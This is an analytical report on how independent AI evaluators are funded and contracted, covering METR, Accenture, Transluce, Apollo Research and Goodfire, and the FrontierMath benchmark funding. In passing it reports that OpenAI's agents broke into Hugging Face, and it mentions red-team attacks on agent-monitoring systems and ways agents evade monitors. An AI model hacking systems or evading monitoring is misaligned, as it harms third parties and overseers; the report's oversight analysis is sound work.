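METR has also become much richer. Its *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which CNBC compares with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Much of the earlier money came from one source. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that it would receive about $17 million of a $38 million package raised through a collaborative funding scheme for charitable projects. An organisation with that much support can risk displeasing a company that isn't paying it.

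METR's free computing is harder to measure, though OpenAI counts such subsidies as compensation. To include it in financial dependence, an evaluator would have to estimate what it would otherwise have paid. An evaluator with $10 million in cash and $2.5 million worth of free computing would be getting 20% of its total resources from developers, more than the auditors' limit, even if they gave it no money. The list price would overstate the benefit if the evaluator would have run fewer tests at its own expense. Still, an evaluator could publish its estimate, and one with $71 million in commitments could also pay for more of its computing itself.

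METR depends on developers for access to unreleased models, which no donor can provide. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how its Frontier Risk Report relied on the most capable internal models at four developers, and each of them can refuse access next time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate. METR took no payment for this work. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team at first had only two days on site, and that OpenAI then invited it back twice, for six days in all. (The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) A team that relies on its host for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it until the team has seen everything it needs.

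METR's blog index gives a crude estimate of which developer METR depends on most for access. For January to early November 2026, it lists eight assessments of individual developers' models, risk reports or monitoring systems, six concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI. The index leaves out some of METR's work, including the Frontier Risk Report, so the real split is probably less uneven. A developer's share also rises when it lets evaluators in more often, so Anthropic could make METR look more independent of it by cooperating less, even though this would leave nobody better informed.

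There is some evidence that METR can deliver bad news and keep its access. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic continued to work with METR, which published three more assessments of the company that autumn. This is mildly reassuring, but companies invite people to attack their systems in order to find vulnerabilities. A report that a product wasn't fit for release would be a harder test.

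### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest sum in this field is attached to Anthropic's partnership with Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. The figure is planned spending by each company, not a fee, and Anthropic's part could include its own staff and systems.

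Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluations. Even if the fees totaled $1 billion over five years, they would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. The limit on financial dependence for auditors is about 50 times that.

Financial dependence should be measured for Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that will lead the work, rather than for Accenture as a whole. A contract that is trivial for Accenture could be a large part of Faculty's income. Under the accountants' code, audit firms should consider whether one office or partner depends on a client even when the whole firm does not.

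Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products, and disclosing the evaluation fee would not reveal that income. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When the two firms expanded their commercial partnership in December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group built around Claude and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture helps other companies adopt AI, so if its evaluators found that Claude's safeguards were poor, their colleagues would have a harder time selling Claude.

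The accountants' code bars an audit firm from having a close business relationship with an audit client, unless the relationship is insignificant to both sides and any money involved is immaterial. Marketing the client's products is one of the code's examples of a close relationship. A joint business group with 30,000 trained staff is hard to call insignificant, so an auditor in Accenture's place would probably have to choose between the audit and the business group.

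Accenture has some reasons to report problems candidly. It uses Claude heavily and recommends it to clients who would be furious if it had kept quiet about a dangerous fault. It is also an important customer, so Anthropic has something to lose by falling out with it over a report. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the deal isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and become less dependent on Anthropic. But Anthropic can also bring in other evaluators and give more work to the ones it prefers.

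Anthropic has been open about the weakness of the funding. Its announcement said that there is no settled system for paying independent evaluators, that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for now because the work was urgent. Urgency is a fair reason for starting before a better system exists, but it doesn't explain choosing a firm with such a large commercial interest in Claude.

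### Who is paid in OpenAI's pilot

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as outside organisations that would work inside the company. They have quite different financial relationships with OpenAI.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI for the six-week pilot. OpenAI will cover the computing, supply devices and infrastructure, and provide a temporary workspace. Only OpenAI could sensibly provide these, since Transluce's staff have to work on OpenAI's premises with its unreleased models.

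Transluce's financial dependence on OpenAI is close to zero, but it still relies on OpenAI for access. The two intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, and haven't settled the details. The pilot begins in early December and lasts six weeks, so it should end in mid-January. Transluce will probably be writing up its findings at about the time it is negotiating that access, when it will depend most on OpenAI's goodwill.

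METR bans payment from AI companies, which rules out cash in its case. The other two cases are less certain. If OpenAI still follows its 2025 policy, it offered to pay all four assessors, and a reader should allow for the possibility that any of them accepted unless it says otherwise. An assessor may not be free to say, because the sample contract clauses OpenAI published with that policy treat the agreement's terms as confidential.

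Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether its models try to subvert the controls on them. That is two years of one person's work, which is expensive. If OpenAI pays, Apollo Research has a financial reason to keep it as a client. If Apollo Research's other income covers the work, its backers are subsidising something useful to a very rich company, which Epoch AI sets its prices to avoid.

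Apollo Research also has some commercial reason to find that AI misbehaves, because it sells protection against misbehaving AI. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes Watcher, a product for monitoring coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. This incentive is the opposite of the one a developer's payment may create, which is to be too lenient toward the developer.

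Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is the furthest from the usual idea of an independent assessor. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

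If the report is right, any fee for the pilot matters little, because a start-up that might one day sell itself to a developer has far more at stake in the relationship than a few months of consulting fees. But Goodfire apparently turned down the $5 billion, which is better evidence of independence than most evaluators could offer. Mowshowitz invites his readers to draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives.

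### Shares, donors and friends

Disclosing every fee would still leave some ties to developers hidden. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks within a diversified portfolio, and explains that gains would give it more to spend when its work mattered most. This is a reasonable hedge. A single benchmark result is unlikely to move a diversified portfolio, but shares in one developer would be a greater concern.

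An evaluator's donors can also own shares in the developer. In 2021 Anthropic announced its first large funding round, led by the investor Jaan Tallinn, with Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the participants. All three are connected to donors on Epoch AI's list. Tallinn gave Epoch AI $600,000 in his own name and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports it. Moskovitz is a principal funder of Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Bak-Coleman mapped the field using links of this kind.

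A donor's stake in a developer is a much weaker link than a fee. Foundation staff choose the grants, and an investor who wanted only to protect his shares would have little reason to pay for tests of the company's products. The conflict could also affect reports on rivals more than reports on the company itself, since someone with a stake in Anthropic might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. But these donors provide most of the money that lets evaluators work without developers' fees. An evaluator that refuses those fees may therefore depend on people who own part of a developer, and its readers should be able to find that out.

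Friendships and career moves are even harder to quantify. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak of Britain's AI Security Institute went the other way, from evaluators to OpenAI. Embedded evaluation will create more of these ties, because evaluators work in the same building as the people whose work they are judging, sometimes for months. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which are usually compulsory waits before someone moves between an evaluator and a developer.

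The case of Balesni and Korbak also shows that such ties are not always a defect. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed them and a third employee for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. According to CNBC, the two believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An evaluator with no friends inside a developer would be free of one kind of bias, but would also hear much less about what was going wrong there.

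## Who controls the work: the terms of evaluation contracts

Even an evaluator that accepts no payment has to sign a contract before it can see an unreleased model. At a minimum, the contract requires confidentiality, but it often also includes independence terms, which determine what questions the evaluator may ask, what it may examine and what it may publish.

Most of these terms have a legitimate purpose. Developers hold trade secrets, customers' private conversations and models that criminals would like to steal, and each outsider given access increases the risk of a leak. A term does harm when it is broader than its purpose requires, or when the developer uses it and readers never find out.

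### Choosing the evaluator and the question

The developer nearly always chooses who evaluates its models. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments since 2023, 19 of them marked as done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and test.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator could hire the one least likely to find anything. But it also needs someone competent who can protect a very sensitive product. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer should still ask about an evaluator's security.

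In its pilot with Transluce, OpenAI must also approve each Transluce staff member who will work on its premises. Transluce writes that OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but an outsider couldn't tell if OpenAI used one of them to keep out a critic.

An evaluator can answer its question honestly and still mislead readers if the question was narrow. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download. OpenAI had trained the model on harmful tasks to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. According to METR, OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved or added to the tests, and were feasible within 14 business days. An earlier version of these criteria had also covered safeguards. METR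 did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

The deadline made sense, since advice that took six months to follow would have been useless before the launch. METR also accomplished a lot within its narrow brief, sending 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. But someone who read only that METR had reviewed the experiments might assume that METR considered the release safe, although assessing the release's safety was never part of its task.

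The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a similar limit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI covered the period before and after in its own report, which the outside investigators did not see before publication. METR (2026) writes that checking that report's claims was outside the scope of their work, so readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account of anything outside that week.

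Some commissions are broader. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes its independent lab work as open-ended testing, in which outside teams apply their own methods. The agreement for the November 2026 pilot fixes which training run METR will examine in its alignment assessment, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The run is OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. Choosing the largest run leaves OpenAI less room to pick one that would make it look good.

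### Access and data

The evaluator's access limits what it can find. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had flagged gaps in the data, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. If they had left after the two days first planned, they would have had to work from an incomplete record.

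Developers told evaluators that they feared embedded staff might take secrets to a rival, according to Reuters' sources. One measure under discussion was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work. This would make leaks harder, but it would also show the developer which problems the evaluators were pursuing, and employees would be less likely to raise concerns in front of a colleague. OpenAI has already done something like this. When METR and Redwood tested its system for monitoring AI agents in July and August 2026, their two researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

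Transluce's agreement with OpenAI includes a partial remedy. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Contracts must also settle who keeps the data, including the evaluator's test questions, the model's answers and the evaluator's notes. A developer that keeps the questions could train on them, but it may need the logs to detect misuse or check a finding it disputes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a 2025 questionnaire that evaluators could ask it not to retain their data, but that this was not always technically possible before a release. Evaluators most need the protection at that stage. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI replied that it would ask evaluators whether it could keep the records.

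The opposite problem arises when the evaluator can't keep any of the evidence. If it all stays on the developer's laptop, the evaluator can't go back to it when someone questions the report a year later, or show it to another researcher.

### Secrecy about the contract

Some developers keep even the evaluator's name secret. Zhipu AI told the Future of Life Institute that it intended to share its model with certain independent organisations but preferred not to name them. xAI replied that it had commissioned no outside testing of the kind the institute asked about. xAI's answer is worse news about the testing but more useful to readers, because nobody can check the work of an unnamed evaluator.

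Secrecy can be reasonable for a while. If thieves know which small nonprofit has a copy of an unreleased model, or access to one, they may attack the nonprofit instead of the better-defended developer. Evaluators may also want to keep their prices from competitors. These reasons could justify hiding the evaluator's name until the model is released, and its fee for longer, but they don't justify hiding whether the evaluator was free to publish.

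Apollo Research and Transluce have published the main terms of their OpenAI pilots, which suggests that the parties can agree to set aside the confidentiality terms in OpenAI's 2025 sample clauses. Other contracts are less accessible. Reuters saw one that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, but most readers will never see it.

### Review, redaction and veto

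Developers can influence a finished report in three ways, and people often call all three "approval". Pre-publication review lets the developer read a draft and comment on it. A redaction right lets it remove specified kinds of information before the report is published. A publication veto lets it prevent a finding from being published.

A developer's review catches factual mistakes, which is useful even to a hostile evaluator, but the developer can also use it to argue about tone. After OpenAI commented on the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood corrected it and also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their findings. According to the summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions apart from what the text notes. This helps readers judge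 the redactions, but it helps less with emphasis. Two versions of a report can contain the same facts and alarm readers to quite different degrees, and readers see only one of them.

For its gpt-oss review, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement under which OpenAI had to review and approve its post. METR writes that this process did not change its conclusions but did lead to one material edit, a redaction.

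METR recommended that OpenAI set out clear criteria for calling a model "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. To explain how OpenAI had responded, METR compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI considers the contents of its drafts confidential, so METR removed the reference to the draft at OpenAI's request.

Companies have good reason to protect drafts, since researchers would write less freely if outsiders could quote text they had dropped. But the edit removed evidence about the point on which METR was least satisfied. Of the six recommendations METR marked as most urgent, this was the only one it judged OpenAI to have addressed only partly. OpenAI later told METR that it had thresholds set in advance for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them. We know about the edit only because METR was able to disclose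 it in a footnote.

A developer's right to redact confidential information can become almost a veto over publication if "confidential" covers everything an evaluator learns. The terms OpenAI described to the Future of Life Institute come close to this. Evaluators could publish freely about tests on the released model, but results from testing before release were under a nondisclosure agreement or needed prior approval. OpenAI also had the final say over what appeared in its system cards.

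METR divided control differently for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each participating developer, and each developer approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report itself. Under this arrangement, a developer could withhold a fact but not the judgement METR based on it.

The most useful safeguard is probably the evaluator's right to tell readers when something has been removed. When METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system, OpenAI received the full 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Secrecy was unusually well justified in this case because the report described ways for AI agents to evade monitoring, but an evaluator could still have stated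 that there was a redaction without describing the weakness. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future work.

### Payment, termination and the aftermath

A clause that makes the fee depend on a favourable result is the easiest to condemn, because it leaves the result with very little value as evidence. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had paid private consultants in some cases and that payment was "not conditioned on the content of their findings". It has made a similar promise to outside assessors, but under either promise it could still decline to rehire a critic.

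A client can reasonably tie payment to what the evaluator delivers, for example by paying in stages as the work is finished or refusing to pay for a report that leaves out half the agreed tests. But if the contract lets the developer withhold payment until it "accepts" the report, without defining acceptable work, then in practice the fee may depend on the findings. Companies that pay outsiders a bounty for each security flaw create the opposite incentive, giving the outsiders a reason to exaggerate problems.

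A developer needs to be able to end an evaluation quickly if the evaluator leaks a model or loses a laptop. The same right would let it stop the work when the evaluator is close to an unfavorable finding but doesn't yet have enough evidence to publish. A contract could limit this risk by listing the permitted grounds for ending the evaluation and letting the evaluator publish what it has found so far. Transluce's announcement sets out terms for access, staff, payment and disputes, but doesn't mention what would happen if OpenAI ended the pilot early.

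If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can complain to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. This is better than no appeal, since the committee is separate from the managers whose work is in question. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance, so an outside arbitrator would be more reassuring.

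Conflict-disclosure clauses require evaluators to reveal ties such as shares or recent employment, and they have few drawbacks beyond some loss of privacy. It is harder to decide how long a cooling-off period should last. A temporary ban on working for the developer stops evaluators from softening a report in the hope of a job there, but a long ban would discourage some of the few people qualified to do the work.

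Developers have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This seems fair for individuals, who can't forget one company's secrets when they work at another. But applying the rule to whole organisations would be harmful. METR has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and if it had to choose, it could no longer compare the two and would depend more on the one it kept.

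### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have editorial independence. Yet two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

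The companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was only redacting confidential information, not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

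A week later Anthropic announced its terms, which NDTV sets out in a Reuters story. It is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may dispute the redactions in public |
| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Similar to tier 2 |

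METR is the only evaluator in tier 3. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. According to CNA, Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, among other things. METR can tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, without revealing the information itself. *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a UA.News article based on a TechCrunch story, says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

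These are strong terms. Two of the three redaction categories protect either people other than Anthropic's managers or a legal right that most companies would insist on. The third, architecture, is more difficult because a model's design is a trade secret but may also affect safety, by changing how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. METR's right to object in public matters most for redactions in this category.

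Tier 1 is much weaker, and Anthropic can block Tier 1 reports entirely. Anthropic's reason is that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a working relationship. New evaluators may well misread results, but Anthropic could deal with that without a veto, by reviewing drafts and publishing replies. For now, new evaluators, which have not yet criticised Anthropic publicly, need its permission to do so.

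Promotion between the tiers is another problem. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in tier 1, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Anthropic may be looking only for competence and discretion, but unless it publishes the criteria for promotion, the prospect of more access resembles a payment that depends on the outcome of the review.

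Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The arrangements are similar in that outsiders work on site day to day, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave.

### OpenAI's pilots

In its November announcement, OpenAI promised its four assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include model checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Assessors can publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

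Apollo Research has described its terms with OpenAI in some detail, and Mowshowitz quotes them. Apollo will test four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls and that OpenAI's monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. It will publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limits, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

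Under the most unusual term, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

The rule rightly keeps an assessor from turning an employee's mistake or gossip into a finding about the company, but it also lets the company decide whether an employee's word counts when there is no other evidence. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning in a meeting that left no record. Apollo could report only that OpenAI had refused to attest to something, and readers would have to guess whether it was serious.

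Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps assessors who know whom to ask for, but it is much less useful to an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing.

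Transluce's main restriction is that it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, at least one of which it will have access to. It otherwise keeps editorial control of its report, subject to redactions, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings. Companies have commercial and security reasons to hide the abilities of an unreleased model. But Transluce is examining how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, and a company could already be relying on its newest model for its own work while the public knows nothing about how it behaved.

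Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz thinks that the partners are credible and their investigations valuable, but that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the pledge, and he hopes it will lead to the fuller version.

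OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Transluce's plan for broader access in 2027 gives that expectation some support. Demands for Slack access can also go too far, since employees would write less candidly if outsiders read every message. Searching only for messages about a specified incident would be a reasonable compromise.

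### The dismissals at OpenAI

The rules on talking to staff came a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The two sides agree on little except that the dismissals happened.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. ABC News'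 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI stood by its accusation that the three had mishandled sensitive information, and said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns, said it had never dismissed anyone for that, and repeated its commitment to embedded assessors. It did not say what the three had disclosed, or to whom.

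An outsider can't settle this. The accounts may overlap, if OpenAI considered something a violation that the researchers considered ordinary cooperation with an evaluator. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak secrets, and usually has good reasons not to discuss individual cases in public. But because OpenAI hasn't said what the violation was, its other employees can't be sure what they may tell an evaluator, and the cautious ones will probably say less. A contract could reduce the damage by stating what staff may discuss with the evaluator and protecting those who stay within the limits. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September 2026 that set out minimum conditions for evaluators, including protection from retaliation.

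### An unpaid evaluator with a veto over its report

A paid evaluator may be more trustworthy than an unpaid one if its fee doesn't depend on the findings and it can publish whatever it likes, while the developer can block the unpaid evaluator's report. Most people would still instinctively trust the unpaid one.

The earlier illustrative figures can help test this instinct. Of 1,000 models, 300 are flawed. The unpaid evaluator is under no pressure and catches 240 of them, but the developer blocks all the unfavourable reports. The paid evaluator is a little lenient because it hopes for more work, so it catches 210, but it publishes all its reports.

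A single favourable report is better evidence if it comes from the unpaid evaluator, because the model then has an 8.7% chance of being flawed, against 12.5% if the report comes from the paid one. But the public learns about 210 flawed models from the paid evaluator and none from the unpaid one. Even if the fee put so much pressure on the paid evaluator that it caught only 120 flawed models, the public would still learn about more of them from it than from the unpaid one.

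A developer with a veto may not use it every time. But if it blocks more than 30 of the unpaid evaluator's 240 correct warnings, or one in eight, that evaluator reveals fewer flaws than the slightly lenient paid one. The unpaid evaluator's favourable reports would also lose their advantage if the need for approval led it to rewrite 13% of its unfavourable reports as favourable ones. The chance of a flaw after a favourable report would then rise to about 12.5%, the same as for the paid evaluator.

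An unpaid evaluator can be less independent than a paid one that is free to publish if the developer can veto the unpaid evaluator's publication. The main objection is that the paid evaluator may censor itself so thoroughly that the developer never needs a veto. That is possible when one client provides most of an evaluator's income, and no publication clause would prevent it. The objection is less convincing when the fee is a small part of the evaluator's budget and the contract protects both payment and publication.

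An evaluator can need a developer's approval and still criticize the developer publicly. In 2025 METR was unpaid and needed OpenAI's approval, but it still published its dissatisfaction with OpenAI's thresholds. Its reviews of Anthropic's work have also been critical. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that one section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. Anthropic had also left much of the underlying evidence unpublished. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

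METR and Redwood have also admitted that when they wrote about the Hugging Face attack, their judgement calls on drafting and redaction took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That concern is understandable and probably public-spirited, but it puts pressure on evaluators even without a fee or a veto. A critic commenting on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed only OpenAI, for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has, which by law doesn't need an airline's goodwill to investigate a crash.

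Anthropic currently gives Faculty, its paid evaluator, weaker publication rights than METR, which is unpaid and can publish without approval. Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's work, and said in October that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty's reports will therefore need more caution, because of both the payment and the publication rights, until Anthropic publishes better terms for them.

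## A test case: OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark

OpenAI's contract for the FrontierMath benchmark gives outsiders a rare chance to check whether knowing the terms would have changed how much they trusted the results. Epoch AI at first did not disclose the contract, then published most of its terms, and has since tested OpenAI's models on the same problems many times.

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems. Most would take a specialist hours, and some would take days. A model answers each one by writing a short program that returns a number or another mathematical object, and it scores a point only if the answer is right. Epoch AI therefore cannot mark a client's model generously, but a client that saw the answers beforehand would still have an advantage.

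### How the funding came out

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 with a paper that did not name OpenAI as a funder. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, and the best models, including OpenAI's, solved no more than 2% of them. The problems were new and unpublished, so readers had good reason to think that no model could have been trained on the answers.

On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. The same day Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Epoch AI did not explain in the footnote whether "support" meant money, or whether OpenAI had access to the problems.

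*'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (Meyer, 2025) reports that an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that contributing mathematicians had not known about the link with OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and wrote that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Meyer also quotes Gary Marcus, a sceptic of AI companies' claims, who wanted OpenAI to disclose the business arrangement and say whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly". Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all.

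Epoch AI then published the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It also had the solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI in public, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

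Other terms of the contract left Epoch AI free to test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. It could also tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, as long as it did not say which one. Besiroglu said that some of them had heard this, but that Epoch AI had not told them systematically. So the contract explains why the paper did not name OpenAI, but not why many contributors did not know that any developer was involved.

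The holdout set provided no check on the score OpenAI had announced in December. Besiroglu's apology read as though the set already existed, but Epoch AI explained a few days later that it was still finalising it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout problems.

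### The released o3 scored about 10%

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI published its own results, in which the model scored about 10% on FrontierMath, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI attributed the score to having tuned the released version for speed, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's tests. It suggests three possible reasons for the gap in its notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its attempts, or let the model compute for longer on each problem. The gap might also come from the problems themselves, because OpenAI used an early set of 180 and Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

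The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If the later set included all 180 problems from OpenAI's set, and all 29 correct answers were to those problems, the released o3 would have scored 16% on OpenAI's set. Epoch AI had also removed ten problems from the private set and published them. Even if all ten came from OpenAI's set and o3 could solve them all, its score would rise only to 22%.

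The model and the computing power it used had almost certainly changed as well. When OpenAI announced o3, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the score of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model worked much longer than usual on each problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test unrelated to FrontierMath, also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the version it had tested in December.

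The lower score is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. Training on them would not explain why the released model also did worse on ARC Prize's test, whereas a cheaper and weaker model would do worse on both. But the 10% doesn't confirm the 25%, because Epoch AI tested a different version. Anyone who took the December figure as a forecast of what they could soon buy was misled, even if OpenAI measured it honestly. The contract with Epoch AI had nothing to do with that, since any developer can report a score for a version it never sells.

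Large gaps of this kind seem to be uncommon. Epoch AI did its own runs of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found that most of the scores developers reported closely matched its results. But anyone can download GPQA, so a developer that inflated its score would expect someone to notice.

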